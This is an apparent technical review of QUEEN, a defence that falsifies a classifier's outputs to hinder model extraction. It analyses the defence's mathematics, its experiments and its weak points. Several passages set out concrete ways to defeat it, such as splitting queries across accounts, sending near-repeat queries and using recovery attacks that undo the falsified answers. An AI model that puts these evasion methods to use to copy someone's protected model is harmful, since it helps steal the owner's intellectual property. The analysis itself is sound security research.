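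QUEEN falsifies its answers to queries outside the disc from the first one, even though these queries are the least revealing by its own measure. Chen and colleagues explain that an attacker can still use such queries for training. Falsifying these answers conflicts with their summary of the idea as "punishing the critical queries and letting the trivial queries pass".

Condition D assumes that a near-repeat reveals little. That is true when the same photograph is sent twice, but the mapping network reduces hundreds of numbers to two, so quite different photographs can land on almost the same point. Each one gives the attacker another training example with an unaltered answer and adds nothing to the CQS. When a user has reached the threshold with 173 evenly spread queries, the area within r of a recorded query can cover 43% of the disc, and QUEEN still gives unaltered answers to queries that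 land anywhere in that area.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 queries, QUEEN in most settings recorded roughly a tenth of the queries or fewer, and reversed a similarly small share. Most of the attacker's queries therefore fell outside the disc or close to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues don't report how many fell into each group, so it is unclear how many unaltered answers the attacker received.

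The overlap rule could also create a loophole if QUEEN records the queries whose answers it reverses. An attacker could then send every image twice. The first answer may be reversed, but the second query repeats a recorded one and gets an unaltered answer. The published algorithm for falsifying outputs avoids this by updating the records only after an unaltered answer. But the algorithm for measuring sensitivity records every new point inside the disc, whatever answer follows, so the first algorithm's recording rule is safer to deploy.

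### A claimed limit on the attacker

Chen and colleagues present a theorem, their Theorem 2, that is supposed to tell owners how to choose r and T. The owner picks an error ε and a probability δ, and the theorem limits the number of honest answers to sensitive queries, η, to

η ≤ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 3.69/0.02, or about 184 answers. They estimate that a class gives out T·d²/r² honest answers before it reaches the threshold, and combine the two formulas into a rule for the radius:

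r ≥ ε · d · √(2T / ln(2/δ)).

With d = 0.1 and T = 0.2, r must be at least 0.0033, so their setting of 0.005 passes.

The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. By this inequality, if someone tests a fixed classifier on n random images, the measured error rate will differ from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 184 images, a measured error of 20% means the true error very probably lies between 10% and 30%. With 46 images, the margin grows to 20 percentage points.

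Using fewer images makes the measurement less certain without making the classifier worse. An attacker who received only 46 honest answers might have a bad copy or an excellent one, and the inequality sets no minimum for the copy's error. The equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues, for example, copied simple two-class models almost perfectly with 41 answers on average, far below the supposed limit of 184. An attacker who starts from a good pretrained network may also need few answers. A real guarantee would require a lower bound on the number of answers any attacker needs. That bound would have to depend on how complicated the victim is and what the attacker already knows, and the formula includes neither.

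The proof has other gaps. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen before anyone sees the test images, but the attacker trains the copy on the same answers that the theorem counts. The proof also defines the copy's true error against the correct labels but its measured error against the victim's answers, so the two rates measure different things.

Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't justify the chosen settings. The estimate T·d²/r² gives 80 honest answers because it assumes that every recorded query has an SQS of 1. The real number is between 95 and 320, and the upper end is well above 184. The estimate also covers only one class, while the theorem's error is that of the whole model. With ten classes, 80 answers per class would add up to 800. The estimate leaves out near-repeats, which QUEEN answers honestly too. Owners therefore have to choose r and T by testing different values,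 as Chen and colleagues did.

### Splitting queries across accounts

QUEEN keeps a separate record for each user, so an attacker can start a new record by opening another account. If the attacker splits 50,000 queries to a ten-class victim evenly among 30 accounts, and each account spreads its queries evenly over the classes, each account sends about 167 queries per class. Reaching the threshold takes 173 queries that cover the disc evenly, even if all of them fall inside it and none overlap, so QUEEN would not reverse any answers. If the queries fell nearer the centre of the disc, the attacker would need more accounts, up to about 50. Feature perturbation would still work because it doesn't depend on a user's history, but it leaves the top label intact.

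Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which defence is running, and splitting queries across several accounts is an obvious strategy for such an attacker. They reply in one line that "IP detection defenses" can counter the use of multiple accounts, and add that an attack distributed over many machines is feasible but would cost much more. They tested neither split queries nor a way of linking accounts. IP addresses also don't reliably identify who sent a query, since an attacker can rent servers with different addresses and honest customers in one office may share an address.

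The owner could avoid the problem by keeping one record for all users. But they would then share the allowance of about 1,730 recorded queries, and a busy service might use it up within minutes. After that, QUEEN would reverse the answer to every new typical query, whoever sent it.

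## How QUEEN tries to reverse the copy's training

QUEEN falsifies answers in two ways. Once a user's queries have covered enough of a class, gradient reversal alters the answers to new, typical queries. Each altered answer is meant to make the copy worse than it was, so Chen and colleagues call this method "query unlearning". Feature perturbation blurs the answers to queries outside the class's disc, whatever the user has sent before.

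### The answer that reverses a training step

When the copy trains on an honest answer v, the gradient at its logits is p − v, where p is the copy's own answer. If the defender returns w instead, the gradient becomes p − w. To reverse the step, the defender needs

p − w = −(p − v), and therefore w = 2p − v.

The copy's answer p lies halfway between the victim's honest answer v and the false answer w. Suppose that for a wolf photograph, v = (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for wolf, dog and cat, and p = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). Then w = (0.10, 0.73, 0.17). A training step of size 1 on the honest answer would raise the copy's wolf probability from 50% to 66%, while the same step on the false answer would lower it to 34%.

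Reversing the gradient at the logits also reverses the gradient at the weights, because backpropagation multiplies the first by a table of slopes, which show how much each logit changes with each weight, to get the second. The defender therefore needs to know only the copy's output, not its architecture or weights. MAD, an earlier defence that changes the direction of the copy's training steps, has to calculate those slopes on a stand-in network.

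Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker trains with cross-entropy or with Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The formula works for both because they differ only by a term that doesn't depend on p. It also works for squared error. It is not exact if the attacker changes the answers before training on them, for instance by softening them with a temperature, and it fails if the attacker keeps only the top labels.

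The formula is the paper's Theorem 1. The printed proof gives the chain rule and then the result, omitting only the gradient formula above. The theorem is correct when p is the copy's own answer. The defender can't see that answer, so QUEEN has to estimate it.

### Shadow models in place of the copy

QUEEN's estimate comes from shadow models, which the owner trains before opening the service. The owner splits the victim's training data at random into subsets that don't overlap and trains one shadow model on each. For every query it wants to reverse, QUEEN picks some of these models at random and averages their confidence vectors. The average, s, takes the place of p in the formula:

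w = 2s − v.

In the experiments, the shadow models were smaller than the victims. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used VGG-11, a shallower relative of the victim's VGG-16. They trained each shadow model for only five passes through a subset with 500 images per class, and training ten took about a minute and a half. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough for ten such subsets, but CIFAR-100 has only 500, enough for one, so this description can't be accurate for CIFAR-100.

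Chen and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that the weights of different models trained on the same problem typically converge to similar stable points, so their training steps should point in similar directions. But the shadow models train on a little of the victim's own data, while the copy trains on the attacker's photographs and the victim's answers to them. A shadow model and the copy may therefore give quite different answers to the same photograph.

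QUEEN may also have to calculate w before the copy exists, because an attacker who sends random photographs may collect all 50,000 answers before training anything. The copy's answer to a given photograph then changes throughout training, from a guess to something close to the stored answer, so a single s can match it only for part of that time.

### What happens when the estimate is wrong

Substituting w = 2s − v into the copy's gradient gives

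p − w = −(p − v) + 2(p − s).

The first part is the reversed gradient QUEEN aims for. The second is an error equal to twice the gap between the copy's answer and the shadow models' average. If that average overestimates the copy's dog probability by 0.10, the gradient for dog is off by 0.20.

QUEEN's reversed answer pushes the copy the wrong way only if the copy's answer is closer to the shadow average than the victim's answer is, which limits how large an error QUEEN can tolerate. The copy's answer p differs from the shadow average s by a = p − s, and the victim's answer v differs from it by b = v − s. The false gradient is then a + b and the honest one is a − b. Their dot product is |a|² − |b|², so they point in broadly opposite directions only when |a| < |b|.

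The table applies this to the wolf photograph, with s = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and w = (0.10, 0.73, 0.17). For each step, it lists the changes to the wolf, dog and cat logits.

| Copy's answer p | Honest step, v − p | Step QUEEN causes, w − p | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), same as s | (0.40, −0.33, −0.07) | (−0.40, 0.33, 0.07) | 180° |
| (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), nearly right | (0.10, −0.08, −0.02) | (−0.70, 0.58, 0.12) | 178° |
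| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), untrained | (0.57, −0.26, −0.30) | (−0.23, 0.40, −0.16) | 123° |
| (0.05, 0.80, 0.15), badly wrong | (0.85, −0.73, −0.12) | (0.05, −0.07, 0.02) | 24° |

In the second row, the false step is seven times as large as the honest one, so a reversed answer can damage a good copy more than the formula is meant to. In the last row, the copy is so confident that the wolf is a dog that even the false answer improves it slightly. The angles in the table are measured on the logits. An exact reversal carries over to the weights, but a partial one carries over only approximately, because the slopes stretch some directions more than others.

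Under this rule, QUEEN also needs shadow models that are fairly bad. Suppose they are almost as good as the victim, with s = (0.88, 0.08, 0.04). Then w is (0.86, 0.09, 0.05), which is nearly the victim's unaltered answer and would help any copy that hadn't already learned it. QUEEN reverses answers only for queries near the centre of a class, which are typical examples that even a lightly trained model may classify correctly. Its strongest falsification could therefore have little effect on the queries it treats as most valuable. This may matter less when the attacker's photographs come from a different collection, because the shadow models are then more likely to be unsure.

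Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN with one to ten shadow models against two recovery attacks, which estimate the protected model's unaltered answers before training the copy. On CIFAR-10, going from one shadow model to ten reduced the copy's accuracy from 52.1% to 50.2% under one attack and from 67.1% to 65.7% under the other. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about one percentage point under both attacks. One shadow model may give about as good an estimate as ten, or the quality of the estimate may hardly matter because reversal contributes little to the defence. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how closely the shadow models' average matched a real copy's answers, which would help to decide between these explanations.

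### When the top label changes

Gradient reversal doesn't protect the top label. With v = (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the outcome depends on how sure the shadow models are:

| Shadow average s | Returned answer w | Top label | Total change from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.73, 0.17) | Dog | 1.60 |
| (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.23, 0.07) | Wolf | 0.40 |

To see when the label flips, let k be the victim's top class and j a rival. The rival overtakes it when 2sⱼ − vⱼ is larger than 2sₖ − vₖ, or

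vₖ − vⱼ > 2(sₖ − sⱼ).

The left side is the victim's margin over the rival, and the right side is twice the shadow models' margin. The victim's margin over dog is 0.83. In the first row, the shadow models' margin is 0.10, which doubles to only 0.20, so dog overtakes wolf. In the second row, it is 0.65, which doubles to 1.30, so wolf stays ahead.

The victim's margin can't exceed 1, so the label is safe whenever the shadow models' margin for the same class is above 0.5. If they rank another class above the victim's top class, their margin is negative and the label always flips. When their margin is between 0 and 0.5, the label is more likely to flip if the victim is more confident. A customer who assumes that the victim's most confident predictions are its most reliable would therefore be misled on some of them.

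The last column gives the L1 distance between w and v. Since w − v = 2(s − v), this is always twice the distance between the shadow average and the honest answer. MAD caps this distance for every answer. QUEEN has no cap, so it can reverse a step completely. It tries to limit the harm to customers by reversing fewer answers.

### Repairing negative probabilities

The formula can produce numbers that aren't probabilities. If the shadow average for the wolf photograph is (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), then 2s − v is (−0.10, 0.83, 0.27). The entries always sum to 1, but the entry for a class is negative whenever the victim gives that class more than twice the shadow average. Returning such a vector would immediately reveal the defence.

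QUEEN therefore returns the valid confidence vector whose direction is closest to that of 2s − v, as measured by cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues describe this as an optimisation problem, but it can be solved exactly by setting the negative entries of 2s − v to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. In the example, this gives (0, 0.75, 0.25). For a copy whose answer equals s, the training step is still almost exactly reversed, but it is about four-fifths of its intended size.

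An attacker could also notice the repair, because a zero would look strange among long decimals. A softmax function never produces a probability of exactly zero, apart from rounding. An attacker who knows how QUEEN works could then conclude that the victim gave that class, which is the right answer in this example, more than twice the probability the shadow models did.

### Why the reversal doesn't last

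Gradient descent goes through the attacker's stored answers many times. To reverse every step, the defender would have to recalculate w from the copy's latest answer each time. But QUEEN can answer each query only once, before the copy trains on that answer.

Suppose the copy starts at p = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), the same as the shadow average. One step of size 1 lowers its wolf probability to 34%, as before. If the defender could then update w, a second step would lower it to 16%, and further steps would push it towards zero. With the stored answer (0.10, 0.73, 0.17), the second step lowers it to only 25%. Each later step is smaller, and training stops when the copy's answer matches the stored one, with wolf at 10%.

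False answers therefore reverse the copy's training only at the beginning. Over a full training run, the copy learns them as it would any other wrong labels. If the stored answer is (0.70, 0.23, 0.07), a copy that fits it perfectly still recognises the wolf, though with less confidence than the victim. False answers that keep the top label can still do harm if the copy fits them imperfectly, because a smaller margin makes mistakes more likely. But most of the lasting damage probably comes from those that change it.

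### Moving a feature to the edge of its class

For feature perturbation, QUEEN finds the class centre c furthest from the query's feature u. It then moves the feature in small steps along a straight line for as long as the top label stays the same. The final classification layers turn the last position into a confidence vector, which QUEEN returns. The top class should be only slightly ahead in that vector.

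Chen and colleagues say that QUEEN moves the feature towards the distant centre. The printed update is

u ← u + ε · (u − c)/‖u − c‖,

where ε is the step size. The vector u − c points from the centre to the feature, so adding it moves the feature away from the centre. The same sign appears in the equation and the algorithm, in both the 2024 preprint and the accepted version. The algorithm also calculates the direction from the two-number point on QUEEN's map but adds it to the full feature, which has many more numbers.

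A small example shows how much the sign matters. Suppose each feature is a pair of numbers, the class centres are wolf (2, 0), dog (0, 2) and cat (−2, 0), and each class's logit is the dot product of the feature and that class's centre. For a photograph with feature (0.5, 0.3), the model returns probabilities of (0.55, 0.37, 0.08) for wolf, dog and cat, and the furthest centre is cat.

| Direction of movement | Answer | What happens |
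|---|---|---|
| None | (0.55, 0.37, 0.08) | Honest answer |
| Towards cat | (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) | Stops just before dog overtakes wolf |
| Away from cat | (0.99, 0.01, 0.00) and rising | Wolf's lead keeps growing, so the loop never stops |

With the sign printed in the paper, the answer in this example moves towards full probability on the top label instead of a near-tie, and the program never finishes. Chen and colleagues finished their experiments, so their code presumably moves the feature towards the centre or has a stopping rule that the paper leaves out.

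Moving the feature towards the centre doesn't quite have the effect QUEEN describes either, which is to place it at the edge between the two most unrelated classes. In the example, the wolf's feature moves towards cat but reaches the boundary with dog first, because dog was already the closest rival. The copy then learns that this wolf looks a lot like a dog, which is partly true. In a model with many classes, a feature moving towards a distant centre may pass several nearer rivals on the way.

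The method resembles earlier defences. ADS-C also makes a rival class almost as probable as the top class, but it adjusts the probabilities directly. A 2023 defence by Zhang and colleagues, which the preprint cites, moves the input to the edge of a decision boundary without changing its label. QUEEN changes the feature instead, so it doesn't have to rerun the victim's earlier layers at each step.

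Like those defences, feature perturbation leaves the attacker with the correct top label. It also makes the answer less decisive, so a copy that learns (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) only approximately may choose the wrong class. Chen and colleagues compare this to boundary unlearning, which makes a model forget a class by shifting its decision boundaries. The owner retrains the model directly in boundary unlearning, but with QUEEN can only hope that the attacker's training will shift the copy's boundaries in a similar way.

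### Which falsification does the damage

In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an attacker sent 50,000 photographs from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories. Across the thresholds and query radii they tried, QUEEN reversed at most about a tenth of the answers, or 5,000.

That is a small share for a method that relies on reversed gradients. Suppose every answer contributed equally to the copy's training, and QUEEN perfectly reversed 10% of them and left the rest unchanged. The reversed answers would cancel another 10%, so the copy would still improve at 80% of its normal speed. QUEEN would have to reverse half the answers to stop it. In practice the balance is more complicated, because reversed answers move a good copy further than unchanged ones do, and many of the remaining answers are blurred.

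Copies trained directly on QUEEN's answers scored 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. The reversed answers alone probably don't explain this. When Ullah and Khojasteh allowed wrong labels on a random 10% of inputs, a copy trained on the labels lost only 8.5 points of accuracy. The blurred answers don't obviously explain it either, because they keep the right top label. The two may do more harm together than separately, or the training may have become unstable for reasons largely unrelated to reversal.

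Chen and colleagues didn't test reversal and feature perturbation separately, which would take only two more runs. In their closest test, they raised the CQS threshold T from 0.1 to 0.5 against a recovery attack. As T rose, QUEEN reversed fewer answers and both the copy and the protected victim became more accurate, so reversal does seem to have some effect of its own. The paragraph that reports this ends by claiming that a larger T lowers the copy's accuracy, but that contradicts the rest of the paragraph and is probably a slip.

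The top of that range may show the effect of feature perturbation alone. Values above 0.5 made no further difference, which suggests that no class was reaching the threshold any more and QUEEN had stopped reversing answers. But this test covered only one attack, which is designed to undo the falsification before training, so it doesn't explain what reduced the directly trained copies to guessing. Chen and colleagues also left out T = 0, where QUEEN would reverse as many answers as it can, because legitimate users would then get no honest answers to typical queries. Testing that setting would still have shown how much damage reversal can do.

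### Whether this is unlearning

Machine unlearning removes the influence of some of the training data from a trained model, for example when someone withdraws permission to use their photographs. The safest way is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for methods that need less and give nearly the same result. *Machine-Guided Unlearning with Target Feature Disentanglement* (2026) divides these methods into those that change the model's structure or parameters directly and those that use further optimisation or gradient updates to make it match the retrained version, known as the gold model.

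Gradient ascent, a simple machine unlearning method, continues training on the data to be forgotten but raises the loss instead of lowering it. QUEEN's gradient reversal has the same aim, but the defender has less control. In machine unlearning, the owner controls the model, knows what it was trained on, and can check the result after every step. A QUEEN defender has none of these advantages and can influence the copy only through answers to the attacker's queries, which the attacker may or may not train on.

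QUEEN's reversed answers also don't target anything the copy has learned. If the attacker collects all the answers before training, the copy hasn't learned anything yet. If the attacker trains in rounds, the copy may have learned from earlier honest answers, but QUEEN reverses only the answers to new photographs. The honest answers stay in the attacker's training set, and the copy learns from them again on every pass, though the reversed answers can interfere with that learning.

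Unlearnable examples are more similar to QUEEN. These are images that their owner alters slightly before publishing, so that a model trained on them learns little of use. Both methods are meant to spoil training done without permission. The owner of an unlearnable example changes the image and usually leaves the label alone, whereas a defender against extraction can change only the model's answers, because the attacker supplies the images.

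QUEEN's method is probably best described as data poisoning, which means corrupting another person's training data to damage the resulting model. Orekondy and colleagues used the word "poisoning" for MAD in the title of their paper. Poisoners usually control a small part of the training set, whereas QUEEN supplies every label in it. QUEEN could in principle falsify them all, but it limits the falsification because honest customers receive the same kinds of answers. Poisoned data has no effect on an attacker who leaves it out of training or who stopped querying before the poisoning began. The term "unlearning" could mislead defenders about this, because it suggests that QUEEN can take back information it has already given out and that a late response will still be effective.

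### The forget-quality test

Chen and colleagues support the unlearning interpretation with a measure called forget quality. They take the name from TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini and colleagues for unlearning in language models. In TOFU, the evaluator compares the model after unlearning with one that never saw the data in question. If a statistical test can't tell their outputs apart, the unlearning has worked, so a high p-value is good. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of outputs came from the same distribution.)

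The QUEEN version compares two copies, one trained on falsified answers and the other on unaltered ones. Both label the attacker's query images, and Chen and colleagues apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They count a low p-value as success, so their test checks whether a copy has become unlike one that learned the data, whereas TOFU checks whether a model has become like one that never did. A copy that had improved would also pass QUEEN's test, because forgetting is only one way to become different.

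The test is also too sensitive. With 50,000 images in each group, a maximum gap of less than one percentage point is significant at the usual 5% level. In the same results, ModelGuard, the information-theoretic defence by Tang and colleagues, also produced a very low p-value. But copies trained directly on ModelGuard's answers for CIFAR-10 were still 74.88% accurate, compared with 87.42% without a defence. The p-value is very low both for those copies and for copies that only guess, so it is a poor measure of how well a defence has protected the model.

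The test can also miss severe damage, because it compares how often each copy uses each label, not which images get that label. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of wolves, dogs and cats, and a copy calls every wolf a dog, every dog a cat and every cat a wolf. The copy would be wrong every time, but the test would find no difference between it and a perfect copy because their label counts would match. The result also depends on how the classes happen to be numbered, since cumulative distributions need an order and animal species don't have one.

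Another problem is that the test uses the attacker's query images, which the copies trained on. A copy that has only memorised its false labels will differ from the other copy even if it has learned nothing wrong about new photographs. Accuracy and agreement on separate test images, which Chen and colleagues also report, are better measures of the harm.

A fairer test of unlearning would include a third copy, trained on the same honest answers but without the reversed ones, as the closest equivalent of the gold model. If the copy trained on all the answers performed worse than this one, the reversed answers would have damaged what it learned from the honest ones. If the two performed equally well, QUEEN would only have withheld information, and the owner could get the same protection by refusing the queries that received reversed answers.

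## How attackers clean falsified answers, and how QUEEN fares

Before training a copy, an attacker can try to work out the victim's honest answers from the falsified ones, a step that Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) call recovery in *ModelGuard*. If the defence turned the honest vector v into w, the attacker applies a function R to w and trains the copy on R(w). The closer R(w) is to v, the less the falsification matters. When Tang and colleagues proposed their own defence, they reported that existing defences could not effectively resist the latest attacks of this kind.

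### Keeping only the top label

The simplest recovery attack puts all the probability on the class with the highest probability. Suppose QUEEN's feature perturbation has turned a confident wolf answer into a near-tie with dog, (0.44, 0.42, 0.14). The attacker replaces it with (1, 0, 0). This always works against feature perturbation, but not against a reversed answer such as (0.10, 0.73, 0.17), which the attacker would record as a dog.

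The attacker also loses the information in the other probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that, on undefended models, switching from full vectors to labels lowered a copy's accuracy from 87.42% to 83.78% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.74% to 54.47% on CIFAR-100. The drop is probably larger on CIFAR-100 because many of its 100 classes resemble one another, and a label doesn't show those resemblances.

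### Averaging over altered images

Two attacks, S4L and smoothing, send several altered versions of each image and average the answers. Smoothing uses random affine changes, such as small rotations, shifts and stretches. Chen and colleagues describe S4L in nearly the same words but don't specify the alterations.

Averaging works well against random noise. If each answer contains independent noise of size σ, the average of n answers contains noise of size σ/√n. An attacker who queries nine versions of an image and averages the answers therefore cuts the noise to a third, but needs nine times as many queries.

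Averaging answers mostly doesn't remove QUEEN's falsification. A reversed answer is 2s − v, where v is the protected model's true output and s is the average output of a few shadow models that QUEEN picks at random for each query. Averaging many answers removes the variation in s but still leaves 2s − v, which may have the wrong top label. Feature perturbation pushes the answer for each version of an image towards a near-tie, so averaging those answers also gives a near-tie.

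Averaging is more useful against a service that returns only top labels. If the service labels four of five versions of a photograph "wolf" and one "dog", the average is (0.8, 0.2, 0), which gives the attacker a rough confidence vector.

### Training a network to undo the falsification

D-DAE, published in 2023, learns the function R from examples. The attacker can't see pairs of honest and falsified answers from the victim, but can manufacture similar ones:

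1. The attacker trains shadow models, whose honest answers are freely available.
2. The attacker applies known defences to those answers, which gives pairs of honest and falsified vectors.
3. Meta-classifiers, which take a model's answers as their input, identify the defence that the victim is using.
4. A generative network learns to turn falsified vectors from that defence back into honest ones, and the attacker runs it on the victim's answers.

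The formula for gradient reversal shows why this can work against QUEEN. Since w = 2s − v, v = 2s − w, so anyone who can estimate s can undo the reversal. For the wolf photograph from the previous section, s was (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and w was (0.10, 0.73, 0.17). If the attacker's shadow models estimate s as (0.45, 0.42, 0.13), the recovered answer is (0.80, 0.11, 0.09), while the original answer was (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). Each error is twice the error in s, but the top label is wolf again. In practice the attacker must also guess which answers QUEEN reversed, and a network could learn to do that from the manufactured pairs.

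QUEEN should be harder to imitate than most defences. The reverse sigmoid, for instance, depends only on v, so an attacker who knows the settings can reproduce it exactly. QUEEN's answer also depends on the input's feature, the owner's shadow models and the user's earlier queries. An attacker would have to replicate the whole system around a stand-in for the victim. Chen and colleagues don't explain how the attacks in their tests handled this, so a more careful imitation might recover more than those attacks did.

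### Averaging the likely honest answers

The partial Bayes attack (pBayes), by Tang and colleagues, tries to recover v from the falsified vector w by estimating the average value of v given w. This average, known as the Bayes estimator, has the smallest expected squared error of any guess.

To estimate the honest vector behind a falsified answer, the attacker generates many plausible honest vectors, applies the defence to each, and stores the pairs in a lookup table. When the defended model returns an answer, the attacker finds the entries whose falsified vectors are close to it and averages their honest vectors. Chen and colleagues mention two ways of sampling, independent and neighbourhood. Presumably the independent samples ignore the answer received, while the neighbourhood samples lie close to it.

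Suppose the victim returns (0.44, 0.42, 0.14), and four honest vectors in the table lead to roughly that answer:

| | Wolf | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Candidate 4 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The attacker trains on (0.70, 0.24, 0.06). These probabilities may be quite inaccurate for any particular photograph, but they restore a clear lead for wolf. D-DAE+, also from Tang and colleagues, trains D-DAE's generative network on the pairs in this table.

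### QUEEN's results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues protected four image classifiers: two VGG-16 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two ResNet-50 networks, trained on CUB200 (200 bird species) and Caltech256 (256 kinds of object). Each copy used the same architecture as its victim, to give the attacker the best chance. The attacker drew natural images from TinyImageNet for the CIFAR models and from ImageNet for the other two.

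The attacker either sent 50,000 natural images, as in the random version of Knockoff Nets, or used JBDA-TR to generate synthetic images from 1,000 seed images. QUEEN ran with r = 0.005 and T = 0.2. The table gives the accuracy of the copies made using natural images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training, no defence | 87.42% | 66.74% | 80.79% | 83.57% |
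| Direct training, QUEEN | 10.00% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.39% |
| S4L, QUEEN | 10.00% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.39% |
| Smoothing, QUEEN | 10.00% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.39% |
| Top labels only, QUEEN | 81.17% | 53.47% | 69.88% | 69.41% |
| D-DAE, QUEEN | 78.21% | 58.37% | 70.19% | 66.26% |
| D-DAE+, QUEEN | 50.24% | 56.61% | 68.34% | 66.45% |
| pBayes, QUEEN | 84.24% | 56.45% | 69.14% | 72.44% |

Copies trained directly on QUEEN's answers scored at chance level on every dataset, which no other defence in the comparison achieved. On CIFAR-10, copies trained directly on MAD's answers still scored 84.58%.

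QUEEN's protection largely disappears when the attacker cleans the answers first. The best copies kept 96% of the accuracy reached without the defence on CIFAR-10 and about 87% on each of the other datasets. The best agreement with the victim model also stayed fairly high, falling from 88.24% to 86.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.21% to 73.47% on CUB200, where the drop was largest.

Even discarding the probabilities and keeping only the top labels, which takes a line or two of code, raised the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy from 10% to 81.17%. That is only 2.6 points below the 83.78% that the same method achieved against an undefended model. The gap was 1.0 point on CIFAR-100, 3.2 on CUB200 and 3.6 on Caltech256. If feature perturbation keeps every top label, these small losses must come from the labels that gradient reversal changes.

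D-DAE+ is meant to improve on D-DAE, but on CIFAR-10 it did 28 points worse and fell far below training on labels alone. Its recovery network must have damaged many answers whose top labels were already correct. An attacker could prevent this by rejecting any recovered vector that changes the top label, but would then keep the labels that reversal made wrong.

### Scores of exactly 10.00%

The copies whose accuracy fell to chance probably gave every image the same label rather than guessing at random. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 images from each of ten classes, so a model that always gives the same label scores exactly 10.00%. A model that guessed at random would usually miss that figure by a few tenths of a point, and would hit it only about once in 75 attempts. Chen and colleagues report 10.00% for direct training, S4L and smoothing when the attacker used natural images, and for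 direct training when the attacker used synthetic ones.

These copies had most likely collapsed to a single answer. QUEEN's falsified vectors may have caused this, or the training may have failed numerically, for example through an overflow. Either would hinder a careless attacker. But an attacker who tests the copy on a handful of photographs will see that it classifies them all as frogs, and can then adjust the training or switch to labels. A defence that left the copy plausible but wrong would be harder to notice.

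### Comparison with returning only labels

An owner could get some protection by returning only top labels, which requires no scoring, shadow models or falsification. Chen and colleagues included this among their comparison defences. The table shows the most accurate copy that any of their attacks produced.

| Attacker's images | Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
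| Natural | None | 87.42% | 66.74% | 80.79% | 83.57% |
| Natural | Top labels only | 85.24% | 61.43% | 76.51% | 76.04% |
| Natural | QUEEN | 84.24% | 58.37% | 70.19% | 72.44% |
| Synthetic | None | 74.41% | 41.41% | 64.23% | 64.69% |
| Synthetic | Top labels only | 65.42% | 24.11% | 33.18% | 38.08% |
| Synthetic | QUEEN | 65.33% | 20.75% | 23.34% | 37.45% |

By this measure QUEEN was the best defence on all four datasets. With natural images, its lead over returning labels ranged from 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 to 6.3 points on CUB200. However, QUEEN also lowers the victim's own accuracy, which returning labels does not. QUEEN weakened the synthetic attack much more than the natural one, but returning labels had nearly the same effect, except on CUB200. An attacker with access to public photographs would have little reason to use synthetic images.

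QUEEN's lead on natural images may partly reflect which attacks Chen and colleagues tried. On each dataset, the attack that worked best against QUEEN did about equally well against the label-only service. On CIFAR-10, pBayes scored 84.24% against QUEEN and 84.57% against the label-only service, and on Caltech256 it scored 72.44% and 72.65%. D-DAE scored 58.37% and 58.61% on CIFAR-100, and 70.19% and 72.18% on CUB200. These attackers apparently learned little from QUEEN's probabilities beyond the top class.

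A recovery attack can improve on plain labels even when labels are all it receives, because the attacker can use shadow models to estimate what a typical honest answer looks like. For a wolf, that answer might be (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for wolf, dog and cat. Replacing every "wolf" label with that vector teaches the copy that wolves resemble dogs more than cats. This substitution could explain why D-DAE gained about four points over plain labels against the label-only service on CIFAR-100.

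On three of the datasets, S4L or smoothing did best against the label-only service, but both collapsed against QUEEN because they averaged its vectors. An attacker could instead reduce each of QUEEN's answers to its top label and average the labels, a combination that Chen and colleagues didn't test. If QUEEN's wrong labels hurt this attacker as much as they hurt the label-only attacker, the copy would reach about 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and 73.3% on CUB200. Both figures are higher than any the paper reports for QUEEN, and they would cut QUEEN's advantage over returning only labels to 1.0 and 3.2 points. These are rough estimates. Each altered version of an image is another query, so QUEEN might reverse more answers than it did in the label-only test.

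### Why the strongest attack decides

Chen and colleagues describe QUEEN as outperforming other defences in most cases, which is true if each attack counts equally. But the attacker chooses which attack to use, and Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows which defence is running. An owner who wants to know how well the model is protected should therefore look at the worst figure in the column rather than the average.

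The attacker doesn't have to choose a method in advance. D-DAE, D-DAE+, pBayes and training on labels all work on the same 50,000 stored answers, so trying all four takes more computing time but no more queries. QUEEN can't respond to this, because it has no further contact with the attacker. S4L and smoothing, however, need extra queries.

The attacker must then recognise which copy is best. This is the weakest step in the argument, since the attacker may not know the correct answers and can't fully trust the victim's. But a few hundred hand-labelled images would be enough to detect large differences between copies. With 500 images, the margin of error on a score of about 80% is roughly 3.5 points either way, so the attacker could easily tell a collapsed copy from one at 81%, but might not reliably tell 81% from 84%. Hand-labelling would be harder for specialised subjects such as bird species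 or eye disease.

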